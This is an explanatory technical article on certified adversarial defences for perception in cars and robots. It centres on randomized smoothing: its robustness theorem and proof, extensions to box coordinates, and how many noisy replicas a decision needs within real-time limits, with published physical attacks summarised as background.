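# Certified defences for machine perception by voting over many altered copies of the input, and their cost in real-time systems

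## Attacks on machine perception and what a certificate promises

Machine perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as the label of a road sign or the position of a pedestrian. In cars, drones and robots, a neural network usually does this, and small, deliberate changes to its input can make it give a wrong answer. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated bound can alter the answer. The most scalable defences of this kind run the network on many altered copies of each input, called replicas, and measure how consistently the copies receive the same label. Each replica requires its own run of the network, called a forward pass. These extra runs are a problem for a vehicle or robot, which has only milliseconds to react.

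### From camera frame to decision

A camera frame reaches the network as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value that engineers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes these values through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. An image classifier outputs a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. An object detector also locates objects, so it outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. One-stage detectors such as YOLO produce boxes and labels together and are fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then label them, which takes longer but tends to be more accurate.

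*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes automated lane-centring systems in which a network marks points on the lane lines and a fitting step joins the points into curves. A controller then plans a path down the middle of the lane and computes a steering angle. The car turns its wheels towards that angle by a limited amount at each control step.

These networks make mistakes even without an attacker. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best accuracy at the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was close to 91%. In an attack, by contrast, somebody chooses where the error happens and often what the wrong answer will be.

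### How attackers mislead a network

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the network gets it wrong. The search for one resembles training. Training computes the gradient, which describes how the error responds to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the error responds to each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Over hundreds or thousands of rounds, many changes too small to see can add up to a different label.

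An attacker needs access to the digital image to change individual pixels, but not to put stickers on an object. In the best-known demonstration, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They optimised the pattern over many photographs of the sign, taken at different distances and angles, so that it would keep working as a car approached. They confined it to patches that resemble graffiti and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 laboratory combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a car driving towards it at up to 20 mph. These conditions favoured the attack, because the team had built the classifier, knew its weights, and cropped each image to the sign by hand.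 With a roughly random crop, the success rate fell to about 70%.

Production cars were harder to attack with stickers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published sign-hiding attacks on four recent car models whose software they could not inspect. Only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked, although each of those two worked in all three trials. This may be partly because three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. Hiding a sign from such a car requires the attack to succeed throughout the approach, whereas planting a fake sign requires it to succeed only once. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, planted fake signs using patterns that look like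 logos or street art to people but that the detector classifies as traffic signs. They report 97% success against the commercial systems of two leading car brands, so the low success rate of stickers is a poor guide to how safe production cars are.

Lane detection can be attacked in a similar way. Sato and colleagues designed road patches with dirt-like stains and tested them against OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in 80 scenarios from recorded drives. The patches made the system steer the car out of its lane in at least 97.5% of cases. This took 0.903 seconds on average, while a typical driver needs about 2.5 seconds to react.

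Rotating an image or shifting it sideways can change its label, without stickers or a gradient. Attackers can also feed false signals into the sensor. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists lasers that add or remove objects in the readings of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), as well as infrared light, sound and electromagnetic interference aimed at cameras. Simple repeating patterns can mislead a stereo camera, which estimates distance by matching points between two images. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer on one commercial stereo camera. Half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework.

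### Threat models and the size of a change

Because attacks vary so much, calling a system "secure" is meaningful only under a stated threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights, while a black-box attacker does not. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack against it. For defences that use randomness, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers but not the particular draws.

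The literature mostly uses two measures of the size of a change. The ℓ2 size is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to individual values. The ℓ∞ size is the largest single change. For example, if an attacker changes a three-pixel grey image from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.80), the changes are 0.03, −0.04 and 0.

- ℓ2 size: √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05
- ℓ∞ size: 0.04

If the attacker had changed all three pixels by 0.04, the ℓ∞ size would still be 0.04, but the ℓ2 size would rise to about 0.07. This gap grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Most of the defences in Athalye and colleagues' study assumed an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, and if every value changes by that much, the ℓ2 size is about 12. A proof for a small ℓ2 bound therefore covers very little of what an ℓ∞ attacker may do.

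Neither measure suits every attack. A sticker that turns one black pixel white has size 1 on both scales, even though it covers only one pixel. Researchers therefore describe stickers by area, as adversarial patches, which are small regions whose pixels the attacker controls completely. Rotations and shifts also need their own bounds. Shifting the three-pixel image (0, 1, 0) one place to the right gives (0, 0, 1), a change of ℓ2 size 1.41, though a person would see the same dot slightly moved.

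### Why researchers turned to proofs

For years, researchers usually supported a defence by attacking it and reporting that the attacks failed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which made gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still existed. Where a defence contained a step without a usable gradient, the researchers substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Where it used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Adding noise to the input therefore does not by itself protect against an adaptive attacker.

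By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an evaluation against adaptive attacks, but this did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from the main conferences and circumvented all of them, mostly with simpler attacks than the original evaluations had used. No single strategy worked against every defence, which makes this kind of testing hard to automate. Because an attacker needs only one attack that works, a defender has to rule out all of them, and a finite list of failed attacks cannot do that.

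One empirical method, adversarial training, has held up. It trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that it scales poorly with model size and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The same paper says that provable defences require a lot of computation and that their bounds are typically very small.

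### Two routes to a proof

One route, white-box certification, analyses the network's weights. The simplest version calculates the interval of values each unit can take, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, both inputs are 0.5, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. Then a and b lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the lowest possible score of the winning label at the last layer exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, no permitted change can alter the answer.

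Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds. If two units both output a, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic only places it between −0.2 and 0.2. Such overestimates accumulate from layer to layer until the intervals overlap and the proof fails, even where no attack exists. More exact methods split the problem into cases and bound each one separately, but the number of cases can become very large. The survey *SoK* (2020) found exact ("complete") verification the best choice on relatively small models. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who organise the field's annual contest, still call neural network verification an open problem. Their rules would allow, for instance, a set of 100 problems with 3.6 minutes for each.

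White-box certification does not scale when applied to ordinary networks after training. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) judges it either too computationally demanding or too imprecise as networks grow. Engineers can instead build a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the input by a distance d moves the list of scores by at most L × d. If the top score leads the runner-up by a margin m, the label is safe against every change of ℓ2 size below m/(√2 × L), or about 0.49 when L = 1 and m = 0.7. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out, this certificate requires only a single forward pass, but it is useful in practice only if the design keeps L small and the margins large. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, have scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. However, the developer must adopt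 a special architecture and cannot simply protect the network already in the car.

The other route, black-box certification, queries the network without examining its internals. In randomized smoothing, the main method of this kind, each replica is the input plus fresh random noise. An ordinary network, the base classifier, labels every replica. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier would give most often over all possible noise. That label's vote share and the noise level determine a certified radius, the size of change up to which the smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same. Black-box certification against patches makes replicas by masking regions of the input instead of adding noise.

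"Black-box" here means that the proof does not depend on the network's internal details. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) notes that smoothing works with almost any architecture and that computers can process the replicas in parallel. But a finite sample of replicas only estimates the vote share, so a certificate has a small permitted probability, the error rate α, of being wrong. The replicas also take computing time. For certified patch defences, *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues) gives an overhead of 10 to 100 times relative to an undefended network.

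### What the guarantee leaves open

A car can compute a certificate only for the frame it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Suppose the certified radius of that frame is 0.5. If the attacker moved the image by 0.3, the clean frame lies within the radius and would have received the same answer. If the attacker moved it by 0.8, the certificate is still true, but it does not guarantee that the clean frame would have received the same answer. A frame that the attack has pushed well into the wrong class can carry a certificate for the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues make this their central objection, and conclude that one cannot tell from the presence of a certificate whether an input is clean or attacked.

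A certificate also does not guarantee that the answer is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every image, always with a vote share of 0.75. This classifier is useless, yet all its answers are certified. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and provably keeps stable. This solves the problem in the laboratory, but the true labels needed to measure certified accuracy are not available on the road.

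A certificate's guarantee applies only if the attacker stays within the bound, which is an assumption about people that no proof can establish. Someone with a sticker or a laser may exceed an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to drop other precautions. This seems a fair concern about how vendors might use certificates, but not a reason to do without them, because a certificate holds against every attack within its bound and none of the broken defences offered that.

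### The 33-millisecond budget

A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers a new one every 33 milliseconds. To finish with each frame before the next arrives, the system must complete all its work, including planning and control, in that time. If one forward pass takes 5 milliseconds, six passes run sequentially fill 30 of the 33 milliseconds. A hundred replicas would take half a second, during which 15 frames arrive and a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres. Running replicas in parallel on a graphics processor shortens this by an amount that depends on the hardware. The 3.6 minutes in the verification contest's example would span about 6,500 frames, so proofs of that sort are suited to the design stage rather than live operation.

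How much lateness matters depends on the task. Curran and colleagues distinguish hard deadlines, where a miss is catastrophic, from firm ones, where a late result is merely useless, and soft ones, which the system can miss without consequence. Some tasks need only a minimum number of on-time results in each fixed-length series. Road-sign recognition can tolerate a fair amount of delay. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify perhaps every tenth frame and take a majority vote, which would allow a third of a second per classification. Lane keeping can also tolerate some delay, because steering limits keep one fooled frame from moving the car more than 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. Detecting a pedestrian stepping off the kerb allows much less delay.

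Mathematics can only partly determine how much of the guarantee survives these limits. A proof establishes what follows from a given vote share, and statistics determines how many replicas are needed to estimate that share. Neither depends on the hardware. The rest must be measured. Benchmarks show how often a defence is both correct and provably stable on images like those in the test set, usually with no time limit. Timing measurements show how many forward passes a particular computer completes before a deadline. Driving and robot tests can show whether steadier perception leads to safer movement, at least in the situations tested. Attack studies cannot confirm a guarantee, but one successful attack is enough to reveal a faulty implementation or an assumption that real attackers violate.

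## Why a vote over noisy replicas cannot be flipped by a small change

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, and the noisy replicas of two close images overlap. If a base classifier gives the same label to nearly all replicas of one image, it must therefore give that label to most replicas of any image close enough to it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives exactly how close the two images must be.

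### The theorem

To make a replica of an image x, the defence adds a separate random number to every pixel value. Each number comes from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In symbols, the replica is x + ε with ε ~ N(0, σ²I), where the I means that the draws are independent and equally spread. With f as the base classifier, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

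Let A be the winning label, p_A its vote share, and p_B the vote share of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g(x + δ) = A for every change δ of ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ(z) is the share of the area under a bell curve that lies to the left of a point z standard deviations from its centre. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a share and returns z. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. A share of 0.84 corresponds to a z of about 1, a share of 0.99 to 2.33, and a share of 0.01 to −2.33.

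With only two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula shortens to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For example, p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5 give R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. A change of that size could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift 10,000 values by just over 0.01 each.

The short form is also valid with many labels, because no runner-up can hold more than 1 − p_A of the votes, but it can understate the radius. If A has 60% of the votes and the strongest rival has 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, while the short form gives only 0.13. Cohen and colleagues use the short form anyway because they found that the remaining votes tend to go to a single rival. In practice, p_A has to be replaced by a lower bound estimated from a finite sample of replicas, and the theorem still holds with this bound.

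The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can even be a random function.

### The proof, step by step

If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, the cloud of noisy replicas shifts by δ but keeps its shape. The original and shifted clouds differ only along the direction of δ, where each is a bell curve with standard deviation σ and their centres are ‖δ‖₂ apart (the ℓ2 length of δ). In a 224 by 224 colour image with σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has an ℓ2 length of about 194, but a change of length 1 still matters because nearly all of that noise is perpendicular to δ, where the two clouds are identical. The overlap between the clouds therefore depends on ‖δ‖₂ and σ, and not on the number of pixels.

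Overlap alone gives a rough guarantee. When σ = 0.5 and the change has size 0.5, the two curves share about 62% of their area. Moving from one cloud to the other can lower label A's vote share by at most the remaining 38 percentage points, so a share of 0.99 stays above 0.6. Applied to larger changes, the same argument certifies a radius of 0.66. This is too pessimistic because it assumes that A loses everything in the region the cloud leaves and gains nothing in the region it enters, whereas a label with 99% of the original cloud must cover most of both regions.

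In the worst case, an opponent designs the base classifier to give A as few votes as possible in the shifted cloud around x + δ, while still giving A at least p_A of the votes in the original cloud around x. To do this, the opponent ranks points by the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original. Assigning a point with a low ratio to A adds much more to A's share of the votes at x than at x + δ. The opponent therefore assigns the points with the lowest ratios to A first, and stops once A's share at x reaches p_A.

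Suppose four regions hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the original cloud, and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the shifted one. A must have 70% of the original cloud. If the opponent gives A the first two regions, A keeps only 30% of the shifted cloud. Giving A the first, third and fourth regions also meets the requirement, but A then keeps 80% of the shifted cloud.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on statistical tests, shows that the lowest-ratio choice is always optimal. Let S be the set of points with a ratio of at most t, and let T be any other set that holds at least as much of the original cloud. Changing S into T removes points with ratios of at most t and adds points with ratios above t. The added points hold at least as much of the original cloud as the removed ones, and they hold more of the shifted cloud per unit of the original. So T holds at least as much of the shifted cloud as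 S.

For two Gaussian clouds, the ratio at a point z is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) ),

which rises steadily in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it. The points below a cut-off are therefore all the points on one side of a flat boundary, which mathematicians call a half-space. The worst possible base classifier returns A on the near side of this boundary and another label on the far side.

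It remains to place the boundary. For the near side to hold a share p_A of the cloud around x, the boundary must lie Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations beyond x. From x + δ, the same boundary is closer by ‖δ‖₂, or ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations. Hence

vote share of A at x + δ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

By the symmetric argument, the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Label A stays ahead as long as its lower bound exceeds the runner-up's upper bound, and solving that inequality for ‖δ‖₂ gives R.

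For p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the guaranteed vote share falls as the attack grows:

| ℓ2 size of the change | Guaranteed vote share of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1.16 | 0.50 |

Near the edge of the radius, the majority can be small. An attacker who cannot flip the label may still be able to push the vote towards a tie, and Cohen and colleagues point out that this can force a defence with a limited number of replicas to abstain. To keep the vote share above some level P, a designer can use the smaller radius σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)), which is 0.74 in this example for P = 0.8.

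*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives another proof, which is useful later for numerical outputs. It converts the vote share to standard deviations with Φ⁻¹ and shows that the converted value changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the input. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 2 per unit. A vote share of 0.99 converts to 2.33 and a tie converts to 0, so an attacker has to change the input by at least 1.16 to reach a tie.

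### When the radius is exact and when it is too small

The formula gives the largest radius R that the base classifier's vote shares alone can guarantee. For any change δ larger than R, the half-space classifier from the proof has exactly the observed vote shares at x, but its vote no longer returns label A at x + δ. The observed vote shares are not enough to rule out that the car is running this classifier.

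If the base classifier has a single flat boundary, smoothing leaves its labels unchanged and R equals the distance to the boundary. Real networks have curved and broken boundaries, and for them the certified radius can be far smaller than the distance to the smoothed classifier's boundary. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case in one dimension, in which the base classifier returns one label inside an interval around zero and another everywhere else. With σ = 1 and an interval from −0.613 to 0.613, the outer label wins at zero with 54% of the votes, and the theorem certifies a radius of 0.1. Moving the input away from zero only increases the outer label's share, so no change of any size can flip the vote. A small radius therefore means only that the proof doesn't cover larger changes, and an attack may or may not exist just beyond it.

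### What the earlier bounds lost

Two groups had proved guarantees for the same procedure a year earlier, with smaller radii. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed theirs from a technique for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's personal record. Differential privacy adds noise so that changing one record in a database barely changes the distribution of the published result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their condition limits how far any probability can move between x and x + δ:

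P(outcome at x) ≤ e^β × P(outcome at x + δ) + γ.

Two constants, β and γ, limit how much a small change δ to the input can shift the vote. Each label's probability over noisy copies of the original input is at most e^β times its probability over noisy copies of the changed input, plus γ, and the same holds with the two inputs swapped. Applying this inequality to the winner and the runner-up, whose probabilities on the original input are p_A and p_B, shows that the change cannot flip the vote if p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β)γ. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ satisfies the inequality with γ = 1.25 × exp(−σ²β²/(2‖δ‖₂²)), but the standard result covers only β up to 1.

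For p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the best permitted β is 1 and the radius is about 0.28, less than half of what the rough overlap argument gives. Much of the gap comes from the restriction on β, which limits the radius to 0.57σ, or 0.29 in this example, even when the vote is unanimous, whereas the radius of Cohen and colleagues grows without limit as the vote share approaches 1. Still, Lecuyer and colleagues were the first to certify a network on ImageNet.

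Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the two constants with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. Each member of the family has an order a, and for the two noise clouds the divergence is a‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²). Passing the replicas through a network cannot increase it, so the divergence between the two sets of votes is no larger. Li and colleagues then calculated the smallest divergence at which the winning label could change:

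−log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = [(p_A^(1−a) + p_B^(1−a))/2]^(1/(1−a)).

As long as the divergence between the clouds stays below this threshold, the label cannot change. The argument works for every order above 1, so the defender can pick the order that gives the largest radius. In the running example, the best order is about 1.4 and gives a radius of 0.95, which is most of the 1.16. The radius is smaller because a divergence reduces the relation between the two clouds to one number, and that number is consistent with some vote distributions that no base classifier could produce from these clouds.

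*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a newer formulation of privacy theory to derive the same radius as Cohen and colleagues, so the theory itself did not cause the small radius of 2018. Instead of one pair of constants, the newer formulation tracks the full trade-off between the two kinds of error in telling the two clouds apart.

Divergences also remain useful where the half-space argument becomes unmanageable. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) certifies systems against attackers who tamper with both the training data and the test input. Its noise scheme draws random subsets of the training data and then perturbs them, so the density ratio is a mixture of an enormous number of terms. Divergence bounds for the separate parts are much easier to combine.

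### Denoisers, filters and repeated noise

The proof requires that the same rule process every noisy replica, whichever image it came from. Any step applied after the noise that meets this condition counts as part of f. An engineer can therefore clip noisy pixel values back to the range 0 to 1, or run a denoising network before the classifier, and keep the full guarantee.

Discarding replicas is more dangerous. For example, a defence might drop those on which the network is unsure and compute the vote share from the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can then certify a radius that is too large. If nine out of ten replicas are dropped and 90% of the rest agree, the winning label has only 9% of all replicas, and the theorem applies to that share.

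One one-dimensional counterexample has σ = 1 and an input at −0.1. A confidence filter keeps only replicas below −1 or above 1, and the base classifier gives these two groups different labels. The left group's label gets 57.6% of the surviving votes. For that share, the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the decision changes at zero, only 0.1 from the input.

Counting every replica in the denominator, including the discarded ones, fixes this. The two shares are then 18.4% and 13.6%, and the full formula gives exactly 0.1. This requires no extra forward passes. Khilji and colleagues also prove that the ordinary formula stays valid for a filter whose retained region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Confidence filters on neural networks generally aren't guaranteed to have a convex retained region.

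A defence can also apply noise in several rounds and use the result of one round to decide how to process the next. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* combines the rounds into a single equivalent noise level through 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …. Two rounds at σ = 0.71 therefore give the same guarantee as one round at σ = 0.5. Adapting to the input does not itself reduce the certified radius, but each additional round lowers the equivalent noise level.

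### Choosing the noise level

By the formula, doubling σ doubles the radius if the vote share stays the same. But heavier noise hides more of the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes. In the running example, going from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1 increases the radius only if the vote share stays above 0.88.

With a flat decision boundary, adding noise leaves the certified radius unchanged, because the fall in vote share exactly offsets the rise in σ. If the boundary is at distance 1, the vote share is 0.98 at σ = 0.5 and 0.84 at σ = 1, and both give a radius of 1. More noise therefore helps only where the network classifies noisy images correctly more often than it would with a flat boundary at the same distance, which is why developers train the base classifier on noisy images.

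Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a separately trained network for each noise level. The table gives certified accuracy, which at radius 0 is simply the accuracy of the smoothed classifier:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
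| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the finite number of replicas, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ in these experiments even when every replica agrees. No noise level is best at every radius. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 makes radii above 1 possible, but the classifier then gets more than half of the unattacked images wrong. The designer must choose σ before knowing how strong the attacker will be, and a high σ makes errors more likely on every frame a car processes, even when attacks are weak or absent.

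### From labels to positions and distances

A robot often needs a number, such as the distance to an obstacle or the left edge of a pedestrian's box. Replicas rarely agree on a number exactly, so there is no majority to count. Averaging the outputs seems natural, but it certifies very little. Suppose a detector places the left edge of a box in an image 640 pixels wide, and over all possible noise the edge lands as follows:

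| Position of the edge (pixels) | Share of replicas |
|---|---|
| 310 | 5% |
| 318 | 15% |
| 320 | 60% |
| 323 | 15% |
| 400 | 5% |

The mean is about 324. With σ = 0.25 and attacks up to ℓ2 size 0.36, the best general bound lets the mean move anywhere between 49 and 593. This bound uses only the mean and the range of possible outputs, so it would be about as wide if the predicted edge were at exactly 320 for every replica. If the output has no upper limit, the bound is useless.

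Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, take the median instead. Their proof turns the number back into a vote. Pick a threshold y and ask of each replica whether its output is at most y. The share of "yes" answers is a vote share, so the bound from the proof above applies to it. If 92.5% of the replicas of x answer "yes", then at x + δ the share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.925) − 0.36/0.25) = Φ(1.44 − 1.44) = 0.5.

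At least half the outputs for the attacked image are then at most y, and so is their median. The 92.5th percentile of the outputs at x is therefore an upper limit on the attacked median. By symmetry, the 7.5th percentile is a lower limit. In general, for attacks smaller than e, the median at x + δ lies between the percentiles

Φ(−e/σ) and Φ(e/σ)

of the outputs at x. For a starting percentile p other than the median, the limits are Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − e/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + e/σ).

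In the table, the 7.5th percentile is 318 and the 92.5th is 323, so the median of 320 can move only within that five-pixel range. The stray outputs at 400 do not affect this range. But against attacks of size 0.5, the limits shift to the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles, and the certified interval widens to 310–400. The median's robustness depends on how tightly the replicas' outputs cluster, and a few per cent of bad outputs begin to matter as the attack grows.

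*RS-Reg* (Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) offers a different kind of guarantee. The user sets a tolerance for the output and the minimum probability P that a single noisy run stays within it. If a share p_A of the replicas of x is within the tolerance, the guarantee holds up to the radius σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)). With p_A = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and P = 0.9, the radius is 0.52. This might be acceptable for a controller that can tolerate an occasional bad reading, but up to one bad reading in ten is a lot for a system that brakes on a single frame.

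Object detectors raise a further difficulty because they return lists of boxes whose length and order vary from replica to replica. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by label and location and sort them within each group, so that the same object tends to occupy the same place in every list. They take separate medians of the label and each of the four box coordinates. To certify a box, they combine the limits on its four coordinates into 16 possible boxes and check that even the worst one overlaps enough with the true box. They enter infinity where a replica has no box in a given place, so in the example above, an object missing from more than 7.5% of the replicas has no finite upper limit for its coordinates.

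The test used 5,000 images and an unmodified YOLOv3 detector behind a denoising network, with 2,000 replicas per image and attacks up to size 0.36. Even without an attack, smoothing lowered average precision, a standard score that rises with correct detections and falls with false boxes, from 48.7% to about 32%. The guaranteed score under attack was about 4%. Faster R-CNN scored slightly higher than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but its guaranteed score was only 1.5%.

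An attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 lowered recall, the share of real objects found, by just 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the certificate is probably very loose. This is plausible because the method bounds each coordinate separately and then assumes the worst case for all of them at once. But the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five replicas, so a stronger one might have lowered recall further.

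## How many replicas one decision needs

The radius formula requires the vote share p_A, which a defence can only estimate by running a limited number of replicas, because the exact value is an average over every possible noise pattern. If 990 of 1,000 replicas return "stop sign", the estimate is 0.99, but a true share of 0.985 would also give a count this high more than one time in ten. If the true share is 0.985 and σ = 0.5, using the estimate gives a radius of 1.16, while the theorem supports only 1.09.

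Cohen and colleagues wrote two procedures that keep the probability of such mistakes below a chosen level α. CERTIFY returns a label and a radius, while PREDICT returns only a label and usually needs far fewer replicas.

### CERTIFY and the lower bound on the vote share

CERTIFY starts with a pilot sample of 100 replicas and takes the most frequent label as its candidate. It then discards those votes, draws a new, much larger sample, and uses the number of replicas that return the candidate to compute a lower bound on p_A. If the bound exceeds one half, CERTIFY returns the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains. In most experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 replicas for the second sample and set α to 0.001, so at most one run in a thousand returns a false guarantee.

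The pilot has to use separate replicas because the label that wins a sample tends to look more popular than it is. Suppose two labels each have a true share of exactly one half. Each then has a chance of up to α of getting enough votes by luck to push its lower bound above one half. If a defence picked the leader and tested it on the same votes, either label could produce a false certificate, and the permitted error would double to 2α. With fresh replicas, only the label picked by the pilot is tested, so the error stays within α. When the true split is 60 to 40, the pilot picks the wrong label about 2% of the time. That label will rarely win more than half of the second sample, so CERTIFY will almost always abstain.

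The lower bound comes from a method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For any value p of the true share, one can calculate how likely a count of k or more out of n would be. Low values of p make the observed count very unlikely, and the bound is the value at which this probability equals α:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i replicas out of n. For 990 votes out of 1,000 at α = 0.001, the solution is p = 0.976. With σ = 0.5, CERTIFY therefore returns a radius of 0.99 instead of 1.16. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) writes the same bound as a quantile of the beta distribution, which standard software computes directly, and describes the small pilot with a much larger second sample as still typical.

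The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for every sample size. The usual textbook shortcut, which approximates the count with a bell curve, is not safe here because if ten replicas out of ten agree, it gives an estimated share of 1 with no uncertainty, and the radius formula then gives an infinite radius. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, derives strictly stronger certificates from a randomised version of the Clopper–Pearson bound and also adapts the number of replicas to the input.

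### When every replica agrees

The most favourable sample is a unanimous one. All n replicas agree with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound solves pⁿ = α:

bound = α^(1/n), and hence R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The table gives the result for α = 0.001, with a last column for samples in which 1% of the replicas disagree.

| Replicas | Lower bound, all agree | Radius, all agree | Same at σ = 0.5 | Radius at σ = 0.5, 99% agree |
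|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ | 0.0015 | – |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 1.91 | 1.14 |

With nine replicas the bound is only 0.46, so CERTIFY abstains no matter how clear the image is. Ten replicas are enough for a certificate, but it is too small to be useful. At σ = 0.5, it covers a change of less than one brightness step in a single pixel value of an 8-bit image.

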